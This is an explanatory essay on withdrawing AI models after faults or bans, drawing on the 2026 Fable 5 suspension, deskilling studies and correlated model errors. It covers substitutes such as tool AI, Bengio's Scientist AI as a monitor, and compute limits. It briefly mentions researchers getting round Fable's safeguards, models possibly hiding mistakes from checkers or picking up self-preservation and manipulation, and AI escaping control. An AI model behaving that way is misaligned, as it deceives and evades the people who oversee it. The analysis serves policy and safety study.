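A government order caused the longest of the 2026 interruptions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the ban (Fortune, 2026).

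The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company's other models were unaffected, so most customers could go back to the model they had been using earlier that week.

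Security teams had the most to lose, because many had been using an earlier preview of Mythos to find flaws in their own systems and learn what such models could do. A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the withdrawal cut this work short while attackers were learning to use similar tools. More than a hundred executives and security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, over 40 of them within two days.

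The letter said that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. It also said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do what had alarmed the government, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Both can be true, since Fable 5 might be better overall but no better at that task. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

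This weakens the hope that plentiful substitutes will make AI easy to withdraw. The substitutes limited the disruption for most users, but they also offered the ability that the government wanted to restrict. Withdrawing one model does little about a danger that its competitors share, just as banning one bisphenol does little if companies switch to another.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

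The episode is weak evidence about dependence, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly anyone had had time to build anything around it. Many businesses turned out not to need it even after it came back. Gizmodo reported in August that they were choosing cheaper models.

### Retiring a model and ordering agencies to stop using one

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, including some who had come to regard GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

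GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at most tasks, but it did not provide the same service to people who missed GPT-4o's manner. Even a model that scores higher on every test can be a poor substitute for some of the people who have to use it.

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon also flagged the company as a supply chain risk. The order gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch, which suggests that officials thought the products would be hard to replace quickly in some military uses. A federal judge suspended the order in March, so it never fully tested how hard replacing them would be.

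### Italy's ban in 2023

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the ban's effect on programmers in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Austrian, French and Spanish users, more than 36,000 people in all, over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began.

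Experienced Italian programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, but their total output hardly changed. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT made many mistakes, which these programmers were slow to notice and correct.

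The study provides little evidence about 2026, because the models are far better and people use them for much more. Even in 2023, the ban did not cut off all access to AI. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, and there are signs that Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

People still sometimes cite a much larger effect, a fall in output of about 50% in the first two working days. That figure comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an early draft that Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced with the 2024 version.

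### Four working days without any LLM

In nearly all these cases, people could switch to another model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* by asking ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid all LLMs for four working days and record each moment when they wanted one.

The participants mostly went back to search engines, which they now found laborious. Some asked other people for help, although they worried about being a nuisance. Two found people more helpful than an LLM. One stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor. An English teacher who had underestimated how long her work would take had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Others dropped tasks or put them off until the study ended.

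They also said they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and that the results felt more their own.

Ten people are too few to estimate how common any of this is. The study probably also missed the people who would have had the most trouble. One participant said she would not have joined in a week when she had a programming assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

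### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors do this partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas live on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software for some examinations in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

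| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

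But the comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the centres did about 74% more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. In the last row of the table, doctors using the software found fewer adenomas than they had found without it a few months earlier. Such software usually helps doctors find more, so something besides lost skill had probably changed. The study also didn't test whether the doctors would recover if they stopped using AI altogether.

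If even part of the effect is real, withdrawing AI would at first leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never adopted it. Estimates that assume people can simply go back to working as they did before AI would then understate the harm of withdrawal.

The evidence from office work is weaker. All ten participants in the Korean study said using LLMs had held back their skills, but Oh and colleagues did not test those skills. The participants' accounts suggest a difference between losing a skill and never learning it. The Polish doctors had years of practice to fall back on, while the student who had never programmed without ChatGPT had none and said she didn't really want to learn. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this reluctance to learn will become more common, because people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over.

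### A model of delegation lock-in

Someone who uses AI can check its work or simply accept it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that people may end up accepting it even when everyone would be better off checking. The model adapts Brian Arthur's theory of increasing returns, which also helps to explain carbon lock-in. It gives the payoff from a way of working as

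U = P/C + r × n

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who work the same way, and r is how much each of them adds to the payoff. The last term covers things like shared tools and a common pace. Arthur's theory has a similar term. Hila's addition is that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread from one person's work to another's and people get worse at spotting them.

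An example with invented numbers shows how this could trap people. Suppose 100 people each either check the AI's work or delegate without checking. Checking gives a quality of 90 for an effort of 10, or 9 points. Delegating takes an effort of only 5. Its quality is 80 when almost nobody does it and falls steadily to 40 when everyone does, so it gives 16 points at first and 8 in the end. Each person working the same way adds 0.05 points. The payoffs to one worker are roughly:

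| | Everyone else checks | Everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This worker checks | 14 | 9 |
| This worker delegates | 16 | 13 |

The choice between delegating and checking is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating, whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 13, although each would have got 14 if everyone had checked.

A rule could prevent unchecked delegation, and Hila suggests audits, penalties and requirements to disclose how people used AI. In the example, a penalty of 3 points for unchecked work is enough to deter delegation while everyone still checks, because delegating gains a worker only 2 points. Once everyone delegates, a worker who goes back to checking loses 4 points, so the same penalty is too small. This is a small-scale case of Collingridge's dilemma, since the rule needs a larger penalty after the habit has spread.

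The model has no data behind it, and its result depends on how fast quality falls. If AI gets more reliable faster than people get careless, quality could rise while everyone delegates, and there would be little to correct. Hila also expects some people to keep checking because they want to understand their work, which could keep delegation from becoming universal.

### Why a long interruption would be different

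People can get through a short interruption by postponing work. Someone who puts off two hours of work a day for four days has eight hours to catch up on, which is unpleasant but manageable. After six months the backlog would be about 250 hours, and most of it would never get done unless the person found another way to do it.

People also have more time to adapt during a long interruption, so a short one can exaggerate the lasting effect of losing AI. Over several months, the participants in the Korean study would probably have got better at searching, and employers could have hired people or changed how they worked. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes a related criticism of the Italian study, which measured only the immediate aftermath of the ban.

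Most interruptions so far have also affected only one company's models, so they mainly show what it costs to change supplier. That is a poor guide to what it would cost if governments had to withdraw every model of a certain kind, perhaps because they all shared a dangerous flaw.

The timing of an interruption also matters. Most people who lost access to an AI model in 2026 had learned their jobs before ChatGPT existed, and their colleagues had too. By 2040 a large part of the workforce may never have done the same work without AI.

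## What could replace an AI system that has to be withdrawn

People often say that AI has no ready substitute. Whether that is true depends on why somebody has to withdraw it. There are three main cases:

- One model has a fault that its competitors don't share. For example, it might leak customers' data.
- Most models share a fault, such as a habit of hiding mistakes from the people who check their work.
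- The harm comes from relying on AI at all. In the argument that Kulveit and colleagues make, people lose influence over their societies even if every model does what its owner wants.

The replacement could be another current model, an older or narrower AI system, conventional rule-based software, or people. The table gives rough judgements of how much each would help.

| | One faulty model | A fault most models share | Harm from relying on AI |
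|---|---|---|---|
| Another current model | Usually a good substitute | May repeat the fault | No help |
| Older or narrower AI | Good for simpler work | Good if it lacks the fault | Little help |
| Conventional software | Good for routine work | Good for routine work | Good for routine work |
| People | Rarely needed | Needed for much of the rest | The main substitute |

The claim that AI has no substitute is mostly wrong when a single faulty model is withdrawn, but closer to the truth in the other two cases.

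### Switching from one model to another

Optimists point out that software is much easier to replace than a power station, which takes years to build. A company that uses a model over the internet may only have to change a few lines of code and sign a contract. Several suppliers compete, so a similar model is usually available. When a government order took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, most customers could go back to an older model the same evening.

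Switching back is easy too. If a regulator withdraws a model over a fault that turns out to be harmless, customers can have the model again within hours. A regulator can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need to close a power station. The supplier also has a strong reason to fix a real fault quickly, before its customers get used to a competitor.

Changing the connection is often the quickest part, though. The customer then has to check that the new model does the job. Someone who uses AI to polish emails can skip this, but a hospital may need months of testing and approvals. The Pentagon had up to six months to replace Anthropic's products.

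If a popular model were withdrawn, other suppliers might not have enough capacity to replace it. Suppose one supplier handles 40% of a country's AI requests, and the others can handle 10% more than they do now. They could go from 60 requests in every hundred to 66, leaving 34 unserved. But the first supplier would still have its computers, and could run an older model on them almost immediately if it had a sound one. This is a big advantage over coal power, where closing a station also removes its capacity.

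An older model is available only if somebody has kept it. OpenAI, for example, has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Customers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, but nobody can recall those copies if the model proves faulty.

Older and smaller models are usually cheaper to run, but they make more mistakes, so people may spend more time checking their work. Conventional software is expensive to write but cheap to run. It does the same thing every time, which suits invoices and bookings, but programmers have to foresee every situation it will have to handle. The AI system could help write this software before it is withdrawn. Programmers could then inspect the code, which is easier than inspecting the model that wrote it.

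### A service that cut its staff from 100 to 20

People are the hardest substitute to bring back quickly. Suppose an insurance company that once had 100 people handling claims now has 20 working alongside an AI system. It receives 20,000 claims a month, and a trained person without AI can handle 200. These figures are invented.

If the company has to stop using AI, it needs 80 more people. It spends the first month recruiting, and then 10 people start each month. Each new hire trains for three months before handling any claims, and every five trainees occupy one experienced worker full time.

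| Month after withdrawal | Trained staff | Trained staff busy teaching | Claims handled that month | Backlog at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 2,800 | 66,400 |
| 8 | 60 | 6 | 10,800 | 115,200 |
| 12 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 129,600 |

The service gets worse for the first four months because experienced staff have to stop handling claims in order to teach. After a year the company can keep up with new claims, but it has a backlog of about six and a half months' work. Another 20 trained people could clear 4,000 old claims a month, and would take 32 months to clear the backlog.

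If the company could instead switch to another model after two weeks, the backlog would be 8,000 claims. It could probably clear that within days by running more copies of the model.

Combining substitutes would help a lot. If conventional software could settle half the claims from the first day, the company would need only 50 people. It would catch up with new claims in the seventh month, when the backlog would be 33,600, about a quarter of what it would be without the software. If the company had automated recently, it might also be able to rehire some former staff.

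The example is too optimistic in assuming that 10 suitable people are available every month. If every insurer had to stop using AI at once, they would all need the same recruits. Kulveit and colleagues note that human expertise takes years to develop, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. If people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, the supply of recruits could also start shrinking before AI can do that work.

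### Why another model may repeat the fault

Developers train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods. Some also build on another company's model. A fault that comes from the shared text, methods or underlying model could appear in several models that seem unrelated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared pairs of models from a set of 71 that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions both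 got wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best replacements for a good model may therefore also be the ones most likely to make the same mistakes. Some of the overlap may come from the few wrong answer keys that large question sets usually contain, since two good models would both be marked wrong on those questions for giving the right answer.

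Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. A company that used its old model to test the replacement could therefore miss the fault it was trying to get rid of. This is one way regrettable substitution could happen with AI.

In a simulation of hiring, each employer picked a model at random to rank the same real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. However, some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 independent human recruiters might also have turned them down.

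Forecasting shows a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together exactly. Earlier research on people puts the figure at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, together they are worth about

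n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, that comes to about 1.2, so asking all three is only a little better than asking one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

The comparison with people is rough because the people were answering different questions. An event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a set of surprising events would raise the correlation for people too. Spiro also couldn't tell whether the overlap came from shared data, similar training or similar architecture.

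Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this kind of objection to the research on multiple-choice questions. Two models may fail together just because a question is hard, in the same way that two unrelated students might. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. (Nikhil Garg worked on the 2025 study as well, so he is partly questioning his own result.)

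But researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues tested this by analysing only OpenAI's models. The models seemed almost unrelated, and their similarity appeared only when models from other companies were added. The researchers say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

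For a customer, a model that gets the same questions wrong is a poor replacement whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to do next. If the questions are hard, the customer may have to wait for a better model or use an expert. If the models are too similar, developers could deliberately train a different one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow equally accurate models that give different answers in individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce them.

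All of this research is about wrong answers, often from older models. It doesn't show that models share more dangerous faults, such as deceiving their users. The best direct evidence on dangerous abilities probably comes from the Fable 5 episode, in which eight other models could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw.

### Tool AI

If current models do share a fault, a good substitute may have to work differently. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes one alternative, which he calls tool AI, and argues against building AI that could replace people in general. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

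He is most worried about systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. A system with only one of these properties is usually easier to control. A bidding program in an online auction is autonomous, but it can only bid. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, was extremely capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need more care.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, suggests combining several limited systems so that people can follow what each part does. People would make the important decisions, and any part that acted on its own would need a guarantee, meaning an estimate of how likely it is to fail and a good reason to believe that estimate. Engineers already give such guarantees for other safety-critical equipment.

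Many tool AI systems, such as programs that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, already exist and could take over specific jobs from a general model today. Guarantees for general systems are much less developed. The hope expressed in the chapter is that developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down, but the chapter describes this as "a very ambitious program".

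Aguirre thinks that people would lose surprisingly little by using only tool AI. He accepts that medical progress would be slower without fully autonomous AI researchers, and considers this a real drawback. A company that now leaves whole projects to agents would also have to hire people to direct the work. That would bring back only some of the human involvement that Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve. Aguirre still expects AI to displace a huge number of workers, so tool AI would not end the harm from relying on AI.

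### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is trying to build a different kind of substitute, called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI agent needs intelligence, goals and means of acting to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it.

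Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the usual training methods can give a model goals that nobody intended. Developers first train the model to imitate human writing, which may teach it human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people like, which may teach it to please or manipulate people. If they are right, most current models could share this fault, and replacing one with another would not fix it.

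Scientist AI would learn from human writing without imitating it. If a company claims on its website that its drug is safe, the system would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. It would estimate the probability that the drug is safe, taking into account why a company might say so. Training would reward it for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happened after people used its answers. Separate code would carry out any actions, and would withhold an answer if giving it seemed likely to raise the risk of harm too much.

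The argument for its safety is partly mathematical. Before training, a model's settings are random, and only a tiny fraction of the possible models at any given level of accuracy should be dangerous. Serious harm would require many errors that all pushed in the same direction. Training might make dangerous models more common, but nothing in it rewards the system for causing harm. The chance of ending up with a dangerous model is therefore at most

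C × R

where R is the largest fraction of dangerous models at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Those two numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate the real ones directly. To show why R should be small, they imagine a system that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If each wrong approval had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 happening would be practically zero. But the errors might not be independent, because a single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of them. Their theorem doesn't depend on independence, as they say, but without it there is less reason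 to think that R is tiny.

Scientist AI is also far from ready to replace a withdrawn system. Bengio and colleagues describe what the system for sorting claims from facts should do, but they have no finished algorithm for it and leave much of the testing to future work. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

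Scientist AI will first be used to check what other companies' models are about to do and block anything too risky. This would be a way to avoid withdrawing a faulty model, since customers might be able to keep using it while Scientist AI monitors its actions.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about making predictions. A company replacing an agent would also need something to plan and carry out the work, and the safety argument doesn't cover larger systems of that kind. The argument also holds only if withholding a risky answer is safe, which may not be true in a hospital that has come to depend on the system.

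### Falling behind by withdrawing alone

Even with a workable substitute, a company may be unable to afford to switch before its competitors do. Suppose each worker at the insurance company costs $5,000 a month and the AI system costs $60,000. With AI and 20 staff, the company spends $160,000 a month, or $8 a claim. With 100 staff and no AI, it spends $500,000, or $25 a claim. If it gave up AI while its competitors kept using it, it would probably lose most of its customers.

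Kulveit and colleagues point out that the law can add to this pressure, because employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but have few similar costs for AI. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. A country that withdrew AI while others kept using it could lose exports and tax revenue, and might fear that its rivals would gain a military advantage.

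This argument is much weaker when the fault harms the user. An insurer whose AI system approves fraudulent claims will save money by getting rid of it, whatever its competitors do. The pressure to keep a harmful system is strongest when other people suffer most of the damage, as they did with lead and CFCs.

Common rules can remove much of the disadvantage. If every insurer had to stop using AI, each would pay $25 a claim and none would lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Customers would still cover most of the extra $17 through higher premiums, so the rule would be worthwhile only if the harm it prevented was larger than the added cost. A company that had already withdrawn would have a good reason to support such a rule, as DuPont did when it wanted a treaty that also bound its European competitors.

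National rules don't stop foreign companies from using AI to offer the same service for $8. A government could add a charge of $17 to each claim they handle, or shut them out of the market, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Enforcement would be harder than it was for CFCs, because an inspector can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a letter written by AI may look like one written by a person. The government would probably have to inspect the foreign company's offices and computers, and the company would accept this only if the market was important to it.

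Trade measures would do little about military competition, because a government won't give up a useful weapon to avoid a tariff. Aguirre replies that nobody benefits from winning a race to build AI they can't control. *Keep The Future Human* says such systems "would tend to absorb, rather than bestow, power". This is a good reason to withdraw a system that might escape its owner's control, even if a rival keeps one. It is less convincing for a system that obeys its owner and harms everyone else. A government that withdrew such a system would lose a real advantage, so it would want proof that its rivals had done the same. In Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), Aguirre calls for international cooperation as well as limits on who can use powerful systems.

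## Keeping withdrawal affordable before dependence deepens

Most of the insurance company's trouble came from decisions it made long before the withdrawal, when it let 80 people go and kept no other way to handle claims. For decisions like these, Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse, since nobody can reliably predict a young technology's harms.

### Collingridge's remedies and their price

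Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling describe them, include keeping several options open, preferring choices with low fixed costs, and avoiding large units that take a long time to build. His examples of inflexible technology include nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle.

Each remedy reduces efficiency to some extent. A company that splits its work between two AI suppliers may lose a volume discount and has to test everything twice. Small units lack economies of scale. Low fixed costs often mean higher running costs. Suppose a company can build a computing centre for $10 million and run it for $1 million a year, or rent the same capacity for $3.5 million a year. Over five years, building costs $15 million and renting costs $17.5 million. If the company has to stop after two years and can't sell the centre, building costs $12 million and renting costs $7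 million. Renting is cheaper on average if the chance of having to stop after two years is more than one in three.

Early on, nobody can say whether the chance of needing to withdraw a technology is one in three or one in a hundred. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the value of flexibility is hardest to judge in a technology's first years, which is when Collingridge wants people to pay for it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. The mistakes that flexibility would help correct might also turn out to be trivial. Croy suggests developing a range of alternatives and ensuring that at least some are easy to reverse. For AI, that could mean keeping some tax offices or hospitals able to work without it, which would cost much less than doing so for all of them.

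Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners feared shortages, so they assumed demand would grow quickly and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Companies that build data centres based on high forecasts of AI use could create the same circle.

### The enrichment paradox

Skill is a hard option to keep open, because people can lose it without ever deciding to. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of how this might happen. H is people's skill at some kind of work, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they hand to AI. Skill changes at the rate

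α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. People learn only from work they do themselves (1 − D), faster when they have some skill to build on (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. α sets the pace of learning and β the pace of forgetting, while ε, a small constant of 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

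A better AI therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers skill and makes the AI look even better. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.8 while K was below 0.8, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.9. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

Recovery is slowest near zero because there is hardly any skill to build on. In Park and colleagues' model, at its standard settings, people who give up AI completely need about 50 time units to get from zero to a tenth of full skill, and only 42 more to reach half. (A unit might be a week or a month, depending on the skill.) That total of about 92 units comes from solving the model's equation. Park and colleagues say that reaching half would take about 2,000 units, and that a society could need centuries. They seem to have treated the very slow starting rate as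 constant, although learning in their equation speeds up as skill returns.

They also simulated rules that require people to do some tasks without AI, with K at 0.9:

| Share of tasks done without AI | Average skill |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 20% rule preserves 92% more skill than having no rule (0.305 versus 0.159). But people under the rule still end up with less than a third of full skill, after starting at about 0.8.

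These results come from a model, and the sharp collapse depends on its assumptions that learning is very slow without existing skill and that people delegate whenever the AI is better, even if they would rather stay in practice. It also depends on how much of their work AI can do, which the main simulations put at 70%. Calculators are safe in the model, even though they have long been better than people at arithmetic, because they do so little else. The model also keeps the AI's ability fixed and represents all of a person's skill at the work with a single number.

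The evidence for the 20% threshold is thin. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from four real cases, including the Polish colonoscopy study, but they had only one measured decline for each, so they could always find a rate that fit. They also matched the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but that comparison can't separate the effects of technology from other causes. They call the threshold a hypothesis. Regular practice plausibly preserves skill, but the 20% figure is no basis for a regulation.

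### Exit plans and flying by hand

Some industries already have to prepare for losing something they depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires banks to have and test exit plans for suppliers of critical technology services. The European Central Bank (ECB) has also told banks to have adequate exit strategies, according to Finextra's *ECB to focus attention on bank outsourcing*.

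Little public evidence shows whether these plans would work, since banks rarely have to leave a critical supplier in a hurry. According to the consultancy Management Solutions, the ECB's priorities for 2026 to 2028 include reviewing how well banks could cope with disruptions to cloud services and following up with banks that have serious shortcomings in outsourcing.

Aviation provides better evidence. The FAA estimates that airline pilots use automation for roughly 90% of flight time. In January 2013 the agency urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Three years later it still hadn't checked whether they had done so, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed data on how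 often their pilots used the autopilot.

Pilots may not notice that their manual flying skills have declined. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4.

The FAA has since required more manual flying in simulator training, and its *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends practices for manual flight. But Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, notes that the rules still don't require regular practice between annual checks. Leonidov assumes that pilots lose 30% of their thinking skills in four months without practice, which would take them below 80% of their original level in about two and a half months. The 30% is doubtful because Leonidov attributes it to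 an experiment that tested pilots on a single day, which couldn't have measured a decline over four months.

That experiment is more useful for deciding what to practise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and turned off various automatic systems. The pilots could still steer well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells them how to steer turned off. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, found that some thinking skills also fade faster than others. Among 24 pilots, some of whom had not flown for up to two years, gathering and combining information seemed to suffer more than planning or communicating.

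Both studies are small, and neither tested whether drills prevent the loss. But they suggest that an office preparing to work without AI should practise noticing errors and deciding what to do, as well as typing up the result. Casner and colleagues also found that performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. Staff might therefore preserve some skill by checking an AI system's work attentively, without switching the system off.

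### Stopping new models or switching off existing ones

Governments could also keep AI use from becoming more dangerous without taking away the AI people already have. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues for preserving governments' ability to stop companies from training more powerful models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

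Under this plan, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes powerful models easier to train, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, as long as those models could not cause a catastrophe or help someone build a model that could.

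Halting the training of new models is less disruptive than switching off existing ones, mainly because users lose only improvements they have never had. They keep the services they rely on, so no employer has to rehire staff or clear a backlog. A halt is also easier to enforce, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it may take only a few. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted.

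Britain took a similar first step with coal, refusing new stations without carbon capture 15 years before it closed the last old one. But stopping new models does nothing about harm from models already in use. If people are losing skills or influence because they rely on AI, those losses could continue for years as companies find more uses for the old models. The plan also works only if those models are safe enough to keep, and in June 2026 the US government decided that two of them were not. Investors who financed data centres because they expected better models would also lose money.

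Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to stop, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. Some examples:

| Development | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|
| Training becomes much cheaper | Almost none |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost none |
| AI chips spread to too many owners to track | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
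| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| Governments refuse inspections | Reversible |

It is uncertain how long limits on computing would remain effective, because estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, a single chip could do it in about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast one. The limits would become ineffective long before that point.

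For now, Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks between the United States and China. Barnett calls the costs today relatively small, and they are small compared with the cost of a halt. But one proposal would limit direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. That conflicts with Collingridge's preference for many small units. A few large data centres are easier for a government to control, but their customers have fewer alternatives if one fails.

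### What AI proposals have taken from earlier phase-outs

Barnett's limit on training would tighten as training methods improved. Nobody can predict when those improvements will come, so the limit has no timetable like the Montreal Protocol's. More than a dozen American states have considered moratoria on new data centres, according to an essay in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. The moratoria would limit growth and leave existing uses alone.

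Barnett would allow small training runs and ones aimed at narrow, safe purposes. This resembles an exemption, but applicants wouldn't have to show that they lack an alternative, as inhaler makers had to for CFCs, and the permission wouldn't expire. The plan also doesn't cover the harder case of a hospital that needs more time with a model everyone else has to give up.

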